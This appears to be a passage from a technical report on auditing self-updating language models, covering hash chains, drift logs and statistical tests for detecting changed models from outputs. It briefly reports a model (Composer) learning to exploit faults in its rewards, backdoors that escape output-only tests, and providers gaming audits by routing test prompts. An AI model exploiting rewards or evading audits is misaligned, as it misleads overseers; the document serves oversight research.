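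Later work removes the rounding log by fixing the order of every sum. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any single step and get a bit-identical result. This works on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors because the training software follows the same conventions on all of them. The software draws each random number from the seed and a position, and it fixes the order of the data regardless of how many machines are used. Gensyn, the company behind the model, published a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, so nobody has to start from the beginning.

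Reproducible training on six machines with eight GPUs each was about five times slower than training with a well-optimised ordinary program, even though the model used 8-bit arithmetic to save time. With BF16 arithmetic on one machine, it was about 12 times slower. Fingerprinting the training state took another six seconds per step, or 21% of the running time on six machines. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate nearly all of the fingerprinting time by computing the fingerprints on the GPUs.

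Repeatability on one type of hardware adds much less computing time. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that in two widely used programs, the repeatable mode of attention's backward pass, which computes gradients, takes 19% and 24% longer than the ordinary mode. With the paper's own design, a whole training step for a Llama model with a billion weights came within 0.5% of the speed of non-repeatable programs. *DeepSeek-V4* also describes repeatable training with "minimal performance overhead", used mainly because it makes faults easier to find.

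The cost therefore depends largely on where the rerun happens. A validator who works in the provider's data centre, with the same type of GPU and the same software, should get an exact rerun for a small addition to the training cost. But someone must then keep the old GPUs and software working for as long as customers can bring disputes. A validator with different hardware may need the provider to train several times more slowly from the start, which few firms would accept. X notes that PyTorch, the software most researchers train with, is not guaranteed to give identical results across releases or devices. X's exact reruns are encouraging, but they used a single GPU and models of up to 2.8 billion weights, which are far smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

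A validator who only wants to know whether a training history is genuine can repeat a sample of it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that adds a signed record after every update, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. To fingerprint the weights quickly, the software first makes each table of weights much smaller by multiplying it by a fixed set of directions. To check the history, it replays a random 1% of updates and compares the results with the records. With the software, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

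Sampling is good at catching repeated faults but usually misses a single one. If a replay always exposes a false update, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing one false update, but only a 0.7% chance of missing all of them if there are 500. In tests, Liu and Sharma detected undeclared training data almost every time once there was enough of it to poison a model. However, the record can't be used to rebuild the March model, only to support the claim that a declared process produced it.

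### When users want their data deleted

A replay log of a self-adapting model consists mostly of what users typed. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require a firm to erase their personal data. Once the firm erases a conversation from the log, it can no longer repeat the update that used it, and every later version depends on that update.

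X designed the 32-byte record so that training can be rerun after examples have been deleted. When a rerun reaches a deleted example, it puts a dummy in the same position and gives it a weight of zero, so that it contributes nothing. The seeds, learning rates and batch positions stay the same. The system also adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because an average would change the influence of the remaining examples when one is removed. In a test on a 2.8-billion-weight model, X removed a random 5% of the examples and reran the training. Every weight matched a separate reference run bit for bit.

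That is a good result for deletion but does not help with a disputed decision. The rerun produces the model that would have existed without the deleted conversations, while the customer in March dealt with the model that had learned from them. To keep the March version, the firm would have to save its weights before deleting the data. A user could then argue that the saved weights still contain their data, since language models can memorise training text and sometimes repeat it. X leaves the legal question open.

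Deletion by rerun is also slow when the deleted examples are scattered through the training history, because the firm must go back to the last saved state before the earliest one. If 99 deleted examples lie at random points, the earliest will on average be 1% of the way through, so the firm has to repeat about 99% of the training. A service with many users would receive deletion requests constantly. For a product like Composer, a replay log probably makes most sense as a record for days or weeks, with stored weights for the versions that customers may dispute later.

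### The hash chain

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good modern function such as SHA-3, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

Nagaraj links the hashes of successive versions into a chain:

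h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

Here W₀ is the validated version, Wₜ is the weights after update t, and Bₜ is the batch of data used for that update. The sign ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Each hash is 32 bytes, so storing one for every release takes 56 KB a year if there is a release every five hours. Storing one for every training step, at 100 steps per release, takes 5.6 MB a year.

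Suppose the chain has ten updates and someone later alters the stored weights W₃. The hash h₃ changes because W₃ is part of its input, and h₄ changes because its input includes h₃, even though the weights W₄ are untouched. Each later hash up to h₁₀ changes for the same reason. Nagaraj tested this on a small model by adding 0.01 to W₃, and all eight hashes from h₃ to h₁₀ changed. A validator who received h₁₀ before the alteration can therefore detect it without having kept any earlier hashes. But the chain protects an entry only after the firm has written it, so it depends on honest reporting, like every record a firm produces about itself.

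Nagaraj concludes that the validator need only verify the latest hash to certify the entire history. But the formula takes the weights themselves as input, so recomputing h₁₀ from the start requires W₀ and all ten later sets of weights. For a long history, the validator would need the archive that the chain was supposed to make unnecessary.

Checking a single version is easier. The firm rebuilds the March weights from stored copies, sparse patches or a replay log. The validator then hashes them together with the previous hash and the batch hash, and compares the result with the hash received in March. The firm should hash the released BF16 weights, since sparse patches rebuild only those. The check fails if a rerun gets even one bit wrong, so a replay log works with a hash chain only if the training is exactly repeatable.

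Putting Hash(Wₜ) into the chain instead of Wₜ would be a small change to the formula and would remove much of the difficulty. The validator could then check that all the entries fit together using only 32-byte hashes, and would need the actual weights only for a version in dispute. Nagaraj already puts a hash of each data batch into the chain, so a firm can delete a batch without breaking the chain if it keeps the hash.

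A hash chain, however it is computed, gives no information about a model's behaviour. If two models differ only in the last bit of one weight, their hashes are as unrelated as those of two models with nothing in common, even if they answer every question identically. A validator can use the chain to confirm that a model is the one recorded in March, but not to check whether it still refused what the January model refused.

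Zero-knowledge proofs could add some of that information, because they let a firm convince a validator that a statement about its weights is true without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for proving that the weights behind a published fingerprint achieve a claimed score on a given set of texts. The method can also compare two versions of a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a review of the hardware such proofs need, reports that the computation required for this kind of proof does not depend on the number of training steps.

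A firm can also prove every training step and combine the proofs into one certificate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes publishing the certificate with fingerprints of the dataset, the settings and the weights before and after training, along with the random seed where the sampling is public. But the proofs are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one update of an image model with 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a newer one that takes just under a second at that size. Even with the newer system, one update of a trillion-weight model would take about a day if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* recommends starting with adapters, where only a small part of the model changes.

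### Logging only when behaviour changes

Nagaraj considers it impractical to log every update, and proposes writing an entry only when behaviour has moved enough to matter. The software keeps his running total of behavioural divergence, Δ, and writes a new entry when the total has grown by more than a threshold ε since the last one:

next entry = first update t at which Δₜ − Δ(last entry) > ε

The faster a model changes, the more entries it produces, and a frozen model produces none. A sudden run of short gaps between entries means that the model has started to change faster.

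He tested the rule in a simulation with 500 updates and a threshold of 0.005 nats. A static model produced no entries. A slowly learning model produced 29, or about one every 17 updates, and a fast one produced 128, or about one every four. The fast model had ten times the learning rate of the slow one and more noise, but produced only 4.4 times as many entries.

The simulated model has 24 weights and sorts inputs into three classes. The reference set has 80 inputs. Nagaraj calls this "toy scale" and presents the simulation as a check that the rule behaves as his theory predicts. The counts cannot be carried over to a language model. They depend on the threshold and the size of the reference set. In this simulation, an average shift of only 0.00006 nats per input is enough to trigger an entry.

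The rule is also most likely to miss steady, gradual drift, a weakness the simulation does not show. The one-question model from earlier moves from 90/10 to 80/20 in ten equal updates, but its running total reaches only about 0.004 nats, below the threshold of 0.005, so the log stays empty. The same change in a single update would produce an entry. Splitting the change into smaller updates would reduce the total further.

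Nagaraj gives a better rule for models whose updates are so small and frequent that they are practically continuous, which is to compare the current model directly with the model at the last entry instead of adding up the steps between them. Applied to the same ten updates, this rule produces entries at the fourth and the eighth. A firm that updates in ordinary steps would also do well to use it.

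Either way, the software has to measure the divergence after every update to know whether to write anything. This should add less than 1% to the computation used for training. A reference set of 1,000 texts with 1,000 tokens each contains a million tokens, compared with 50 million in each training step of the illustration (five billion tokens over 100 steps), and reading the texts takes about a third of the computation that training on them would.

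### What goes into a log entry

Each of Nagaraj's entries has six fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Chain hash | The fingerprint of the current weights, linked to earlier ones |
| Quadratic variation | A running total of the random part of the weight changes |
| Cumulative drift | The running total of divergence between consecutive versions, Δ |
| Cumulative-sum statistic | The level of an alarm for deciding when to review the model |
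| Distance from the validated set | How far the weights are from the nearest approved weights |
| Timestamp | The time of the entry |

An entry takes up 72 bytes, with 32 for the hash and eight for each of the other fields. A firm that wrote one after each of 175,200 training steps a year would need about 13 MB of storage. Writing entries only when the divergence passes a threshold would save little of that, and the firm would still have to measure the divergence after every step. It would save time computing hashes and spare the validator from reading thousands of uneventful entries. But if the firm hashes the weights only when it writes an entry, as in Nagaraj's design, the versions in between have no hash, and a customer might have used one of them. The firm should therefore write an entry for every release, whether or not the behaviour has changed.

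The quadratic variation field adds up the squares of a weight's random movements, which occur because successive batches of data push the weight in slightly different directions. If a weight moves randomly up or down by 0.001 in each of 100 updates, the field grows by 0.0001, even if the weight ends where it began. If the weight instead moves up by exactly 0.001 every time, with no randomness, it ends 0.1 higher and the field does not grow. The field therefore indicates how actively a model is learning, but a validator cannot infer from it where the weights have ended up. Cumulative drift has the same limitation, as Nagaraj acknowledges.

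Distance from the validated set is the only field intended to measure how far the model is from what the validator approved. Nagaraj defines it as

V(W) = ½ ‖W − nearest point in S‖²

where S is the set of all weights that the initial validation found acceptable in performance, fairness and risk. If a model had two weights, and the nearest acceptable pair differed from the current one by 3 and 4, the distance would be 5 and V would be 12.5.

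Nobody has a description of S, so nobody can find its nearest point. A validator examines and approves one checkpoint, or perhaps a few. Countless other settings of a trillion weights would presumably also pass, but the only way to find out whether a particular one belongs to S is to validate it. The hash does not help, because neighbouring weights have unrelated hashes. In his simulation, Nagaraj avoids the problem by letting S contain a single point at which every weight is zero, so that V measures the size of the weights.

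In practice, a firm could do something similar by letting S contain only the validated version. V would then be easy to compute, but it would be a distance between weights, which Nagaraj rightly rejects as a measure of drift. In another experiment, he changed the small model's weights by the same distance in two directions. V would have been equal for both changes, but one caused about 2.3 times as much behavioural divergence as the other.

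The natural replacement is the behavioural divergence measured directly from the validated version. The firm already has that version's output probabilities on file. None of the six fields records this divergence, although it comes closest to what a validator wants to know. Including it would add eight bytes per entry.

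## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Hashes and log entries are reliable only if the firm reports them accurately. A validator with output-only access can check independently by collecting answers from the service and testing whether they could have come from the validated version. Since 2024, several research groups have published tests for this, mostly to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The most sensitive tests can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, for a few dollars a year. That sensitivity can be a drawback with a self-adapting model, because the model is already known to change.

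### How the tests work

Suppose the validated version answers "approve" to a borderline loan question in 90 of 100 tries, and the service does so in 84 of 100. The model may have changed, or the gap may be due to chance. A two-sample test estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. One way to do this is to mix all 200 answers, split them at random into two groups of 100, record the gap, and repeat thousands of times. About 30% of these random splits give a gap of six or more. That share is the p-value, and here it is too high to conclude that the model has changed.

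The validator chooses a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and reports a change if the p-value is lower. An unchanged model then causes a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a change of a given size. If the true rates were 90% and 84%, a test using 100 answers from each version would detect the change only about a quarter of the time, so a test that finds no change may have used too few answers.

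Another problem is that counting longer answers gives no usable estimate of the probabilities in the formula for behavioural divergence. Llama 3, Meta's open model, draws each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a validator who samples 50-token answers will rarely see the same one twice. The methods below compare simpler features of the answers instead.

### Why identical weights give varying answers

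Some of the variation is deliberate. For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit, and it picks a token at random with these probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ ⁄ T) ⁄ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ⁄ T)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the token with the highest logit.

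In practice, answers can vary even at temperature zero. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the batch's size can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which changes the last digits, as in training. The next request may also go to a different type of GPU. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks. The logarithms of the next-token probabilities kept fluctuating around steady averages.

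A validator cannot just check that the answers match. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which both sides use the same random seed, and contrasts it with tests that only check whether the outputs fit the reference model's distribution. The stricter check needs the provider's cooperation.

Behaviour can also change when the weights do not. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model at the peak, and nobody detected them for weeks. Customers would want to know about such faults, but an output test cannot show whether the servers or the model's learning caused the change.

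### Comparing whole answers

The usual starting point is the method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent each of 25 prompts about ten times to both versions, asking for continuations of Wikipedia passages up to 50 tokens long. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which the tokens matched. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

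average matches within the old answers + average matches within the new answers − 2 × average matches between old and new

Suppose two old answers match in 20 positions on average, and so do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match in only 17. Before scaling, the statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. It would be close to zero for an unchanged model.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with less precise weights or with watermarks in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Detecting changes from unrelated prompts is useful with a self-adapting model, because the validator may not know what the model has been learning from.

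Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from summer 2024, each a Llama model as served by one of nine providers. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than $1. Liang co-founded one of the providers, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

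The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 100 ordinary user prompts to the service and generated 100 answers to each from their own copy of the reference model. They scored every answer by how far down its tokens were in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then ranked the service's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so if its answers keep ranking near the top or bottom, the model has probably changed. A standard statistic, Cramér–von Mises, measures how uneven the ranks are.

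Using ordinary questions, each asked once, makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and send those requests to the approved model. But the validator must run the validated version, which takes expensive hardware for a trillion-weight model. The test was also poor at detecting small changes. Zhu and colleagues tried it on 8-bit copies of three models, with the copy answering anything from none to all of the requests. Across these cases, the test's average power was 13% for one model and 5% for the other two, and 5% is no higher than the false-alarm rate the test allows.

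Zhu and colleagues also found a weakness in Gao and colleagues' method. One provider's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and the matching test reported a change every time. With the space restored, the test reported a change in 21% of trials.

### Watching a single token

Log-probability tracking needs more information from the service but far fewer requests. Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, typically the top 5 to 20. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token, ten times for each version. They average each token's log probability across requests and use the mean absolute difference between the two versions' averages as the test statistic.

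The methods were compared on five open models, each altered in 58 ways, some of them very slight. A method's score was how often it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, a 100-question algebra test 87.8%, and the test of Gao and colleagues 67.0%. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. All the methods struggled to detect adapter training, because one step of it moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning at the same learning rate.

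At GPT-4.1's prices, sending a single-letter prompt once an hour costs $0.14 a year. Running a complete test every hour, with ten new requests each time, would cost about $1.40 a year. The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that resells many providers' models, returned them.

A method called B3IT achieves nearly the same sensitivity from the token alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose an update raises the logit of one tied token by 0.01. Its probability then changes as follows:

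| Temperature | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

The formula divides logits by the temperature, so a low temperature magnifies tiny differences in them. This does not help detect a change if one token is already well ahead. A token whose logit leads by 2 has a probability of practically 100% at a temperature of 0.01, and still does if its lead shrinks to 1.99.

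For two tokens, the evidence that each answer gives about a small change d in the gap between their logits is roughly:

d² × p(1 − p) ⁄ T²

where p is the first token's probability. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the evidence grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the evidence vanishes.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but computers round logits, and small variations between runs can tip a near-tie either way. To find prompts that produce near-ties, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get different answers. It found at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later compares three new answers to each with that record. A single prompt would be unreliable, because even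 if the model has not changed, three answers to a prompt with a 50/50 split will all agree a quarter of the time.

Running the complete B3IT test every hour costs about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. B3IT scored 90% on the controlled alterations, while the best other text-only method scored 88% at $67 a year. But once an update breaks the ties, B3IT cannot show how much more the model has changed, and the validator has to search for new ties in the current version.

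### Fingerprints from a fixed set of questions

Other monitors use the same questions throughout. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes 800 short requests every few hours. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the energy distance between the old and new embeddings. This is twice the average distance between an old and a new embedding, minus the average distance between two old ones and the average distance between two new ones.

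In trials, the monitor detected a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. After each detected change, the monitor makes the latest fingerprint its new baseline. This suits a customer who wants to know when something changed, but a validator should also keep the fingerprint of the validated version.

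*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, and five questions were enough to tell most of 16 models apart. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly compares agents' choices of tools, which may be closer to what a firm using agents wants to monitor.

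| Method | What the validator observes | Inputs for one test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Whole answers | 25 prompts, about 10 times each | Under $1 per audit |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Whole answers, plus a reference model to run | 100 ordinary prompts, once each | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | One letter, 10 times | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
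| B3IT | One token | 5 near-tied prompts, 3 times each | $2.20 a year for one test an hour |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Short answers | Fixed prompts, 800 requests | No dollar figure |
| Multiple-choice fingerprints | One choice from a list | 5 questions, 250 requests | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

### What monitoring of live services found

In the largest field study, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They sent hourly requests for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three involved models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

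Nobody knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits words.

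The study may also have missed many changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers compared each day's responses with those of the day before, and flagged a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A value of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the tokens had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning, which the method can detect in the laboratory, would fall far below that threshold. Steady drift would too, because the rule compared only consecutive days. The study is decent evidence of sudden, unannounced changes at commercial providers, but it doesn't show how often models drift.

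Two smaller studies found confirmation for some of the changes they detected. B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model. Leshin and colleagues asked a provider called Parasail about a change they had detected, and its staff confirmed that they had moved the model to other hardware after a machine failed. As far as anyone knows, the weights were the same. On another provider's endpoint, nearly every check registered as a change.

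### How many prompts a small change takes

These methods can show with little effort that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. A validator who approved a coding assistant partly because it refused 98% of dangerous requests wants to know if that figure has fallen. They can find out by sending such requests to both versions and counting the refusals.

For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

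n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ⁄ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For a fall from 98% to 97%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ⁄ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

With 500 prompts per version, the test would detect this fall only about 17% of the time. Larger falls are much easier to detect. About 580 prompts are enough for a fall to 95% and about 130 for a fall to 90%, but a fall to 97.9% would take about 315,000.

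A one-point fall in the refusal rate means that the model complies with 3% of dangerous requests instead of 2%, a 50% increase.

A validator can reduce the number of prompts in two ways. If earlier testing has measured the validated version's refusal rate very precisely, the new version needs only about 1,750 prompts. Sending the same prompts to both versions also helps if most answers stay the same. In the best case, where the only change is that the new version stops refusing 1% of the prompts, about 800 prompts are enough.

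At the GPT-4.1 prices above, 3,800 prompts of 100 tokens with answers of 200 tokens cost about $10. But a person who spent 30 seconds judging each answer would need 32 hours for one version, and Composer's loop can release a new version every five hours.

### Why equality is the wrong hypothesis

All the tests so far check whether two versions are the same. Two versions of a self-adapting model almost never are, since almost any update changes the output probabilities at least slightly. With enough prompts, a test for equality will detect any difference in what it measures, however small. If a new version were released every five hours, a sufficiently sensitive monitor would report about 1,750 changes a year, all real but most probably harmless.

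A result of "no change detected" is no more useful, because it depends so much on the number of prompts. A test of refusals with 500 prompts will usually miss a one-point fall in the refusal rate, while a test with 20,000 will almost always detect it. The number of prompts therefore determines, in effect, how much drift the validator tolerates, even if the validator never deliberately set a limit.

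Equality tests also detect changes unrelated to learning. When Miao and colleagues changed settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's question), even minor changes led their test to reject equality for some models.

The tests are still useful between releases. If the firm's log shows that version 212 ran from Monday morning to Monday afternoon, all outputs from that period should come from one distribution. A validator who cannot hash the weights can check this for a few cents.

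Some of the tests also estimate how far apart two versions are, and a validator could set a limit on that distance. Gao and colleagues found that one provider's Llama model was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 was. But the distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on coding problems (R² = 0.39), so a limit is easier to justify if it applies to a behaviour the validator cares about.

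### Tests with a tolerance

A tolerance is the amount of drift the validator agreed in advance to accept. The null hypothesis is then that the difference is no larger than the tolerance, so a tiny difference no longer counts against the model, even if it is certain. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) argues that tests with a tolerance often suit deployed systems better, because small shifts may be acceptable while larger ones may call for more validation.

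Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for language models. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test then works like a series of bets that the two versions behave differently. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by:

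(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) ⁄ exp(ε)

Here ε is the tolerance, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the versions. Its values lie between −½ and ½. The test reports a change if the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose a refusal scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, and φ has settled at 0.4 for a refusal and −0.4 otherwise. A tolerance of one percentage point then gives ε = 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 in this test's units. When the two versions agree, the wealth falls by 0.8%. When only the old version refuses, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.79, and when only the new one refuses, it falls to about a fifth of its value. If the new version answers 7 of 100 prompts that the old one refused, and they agree on the rest, the wealth reaches 1.8⁷ ⁄ e^0.8, or 27.5, and the test reports a change. If the new version answers only one such prompt, the wealth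 ends at 0.81.

Dividing by exp(ε) limits false alarms. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε) ⁄ exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the bets do not favour the bettor. The chance that the bettor's money ever grows 20-fold is then at most 5%. The validator can therefore check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The 5% limit applies to one comparison between two versions, so a monitor that compares hundreds of releases needs further protection against false alarms.

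Richter and colleagues set the test's tolerance, ε, by measuring a difference they considered harmless. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with other sampling settings (0.0038). They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. With ε at 0.0038, the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run. With ε at 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less, it consistently detected none of them. In a separate trial on translation, the test needed only about 100 prompts to detect a much better model.

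With one of the fine-tuned models, the test raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two of the tolerance settings. With so few runs this could be chance, and the true distance was only an estimate. The method also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which does not yet exist for deception, for example. It is still unclear how to set tolerances for several behaviours at once. Like other tests that sample prompts, this one can miss a change that affects only rare inputs.

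A more basic limitation is that the test can only raise an alarm. If the wealth stays below 20, the change may be within the tolerance, or the validator may have used too few prompts to detect a larger one. To keep an approval in force, a validator would want evidence that the change is small, which can take many more prompts. Suppose the refusal rate was 98% and the tolerance is a one-point fall. If the rate has not changed, about 2,400 prompts per version give an 80% chance of showing that any fall is less than one point (at a one-sided 5% level). If the rate has fallen by half a point, the same chance requires about 10,900 prompts per version.

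A later method, from Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, decides whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it, or changed it by no more than a set tolerance. Each prompt scores +1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Four betting tests compare the average score with the upper and lower tolerance limits. A "within tolerance" verdict requires evidence against both a gain and a loss larger than the tolerance. The chance of a wrong verdict stays below the chosen level no matter when the validator stops testing.

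The method, called SOLD, also reduces the human work. If both versions give the same final answer to a prompt, that prompt counts as 0 change in accuracy and nobody needs to check it. If they differ on only 8 of 1,000 prompts, accuracy on that set cannot have changed by more than 0.8 points, so with a tolerance of one point nobody needs to check any answers. When the versions differ on too many prompts for this, another language model, the judge, estimates which version is right on each of them, and people check a selection to correct the judge's average.

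Zhou and colleagues show that the usual approach of checking mainly the prompts about which the judge is unsure can backfire. A confident mistake by the judge would change the result a great deal, so the test has to bet cautiously in case there is one. In one comparison, this approach needed more human checks as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD checks confident judgements more often when an error in them would matter most, and it needed fewer checks in total than the other methods on two collections of questions.

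Zhou and colleagues warn that a judge can overstate the improvement from an update if it shares the biases of the signal used to develop that update. Cursor's team found that Composer had learned to exploit faults in its rewards, so a validator who judged it with the same reward model might see an improvement where there was none. Human checks can correct this if the checkers do not rely on the same signal.

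## What outputs cannot settle and what the weights add

Outputs alone can reveal that a model has changed. B3IT, a test by Chauvin and colleagues that uses only single-token outputs, ranked a model altered by one step of fine-tuning as more suspicious than an unaltered one 87% of the time. Nagaraj's second difficulty, that a validator without the weights cannot in general recognise significant drift, is therefore too strong as a claim about noticing change. It is more convincing as a claim about showing that a model has not drifted in any way that matters, because a test covers only the inputs it sends, can miss rare behaviour and cannot detect arbitrarily small changes. Weight access helps with all three problems, but fully solves any of them only if the weights turn out to be unchanged.

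### Inputs outside the test

Suppose a loan model has two weights, a and b, and computes:

score = a × income + b × savings

The reference set contains one applicant, whose income and savings are both 1 unit. If an update raises the income weight a by 0.3 and lowers the savings weight b by 0.3, this applicant's score stays the same, but someone with an income of 2 and no savings scores 0.6 higher. If the reference set also included that second person, any change to the weights would alter at least one score.

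For small updates, each test output rules out at most one independent direction of change in a language model's weights. A model with d weights and k test outputs therefore has at least d − k directions in which its weights can change with practically no effect on the test. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the validator records the probabilities of all 128,000 possible tokens at every position. The test then has 128 billion outputs, but a model with 1.04 trillion weights would still have over 900 billion such directions.

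The count guarantees free directions only if a model has more weights than this reference set has outputs, and a model with 7 billion weights has fewer. Even in a larger model, some free directions have no effect on any input, and ordinary learning may rarely follow the others. Gao and colleagues could often use Wikipedia prompts to detect that a model had been trained on computer code, which suggests that the effects of an update tend to spread. A validator with a narrow reference set may therefore detect a change but badly misjudge its size, for example if the model's Wikipedia continuations shift slightly while its refusals shift a great deal.

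Nagaraj makes a similar counting argument, comparing the information in a model's weights with the much smaller amount in its logs and test answers. He calls it a heuristic, partly because outputs may reveal a harmful change even if they don't determine the weights exactly. His simulation cannot test the argument, since its model has only 24 weights and the reference set gives 160 independent outputs. He advises choosing reference inputs that cover the main ways real inputs vary, with extra ones where decisions have serious consequences.

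That advice helps little against a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list backdoors among the failures that output-only tests tend to miss. They argue that an auditor cannot guarantee how a model behaves from any finite number of queries without further assumptions about it. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

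### Rare responses

Because its answers vary, a model may give a harmful response only occasionally even to a question that the validator does ask. If a response has probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the validator needs:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ⁄ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ⁄ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Finding a response that occurs once in 100,000 tries therefore takes about 300,000 tries. At the GPT-4.1 prices and answer lengths used earlier, that would cost several hundred dollars per version, or roughly $1 million a year for a model with a new version every five hours. A person who took 30 seconds to judge each answer would need 2,500 hours per version. A service handling ten million requests a day would produce such a response about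 100 times a day, so users might well find it first.

A validator who sees the response once cannot tell whether it has become more common. By the formula for comparing two refusal rates, the validator needs about 2.4 million prompts per version to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000. If the response never appears in 300,000 tries, the validator can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 100,000, but only for inputs like the ones they sent. No number of tries will reveal a backdoor if none of the prompts contains the trigger.

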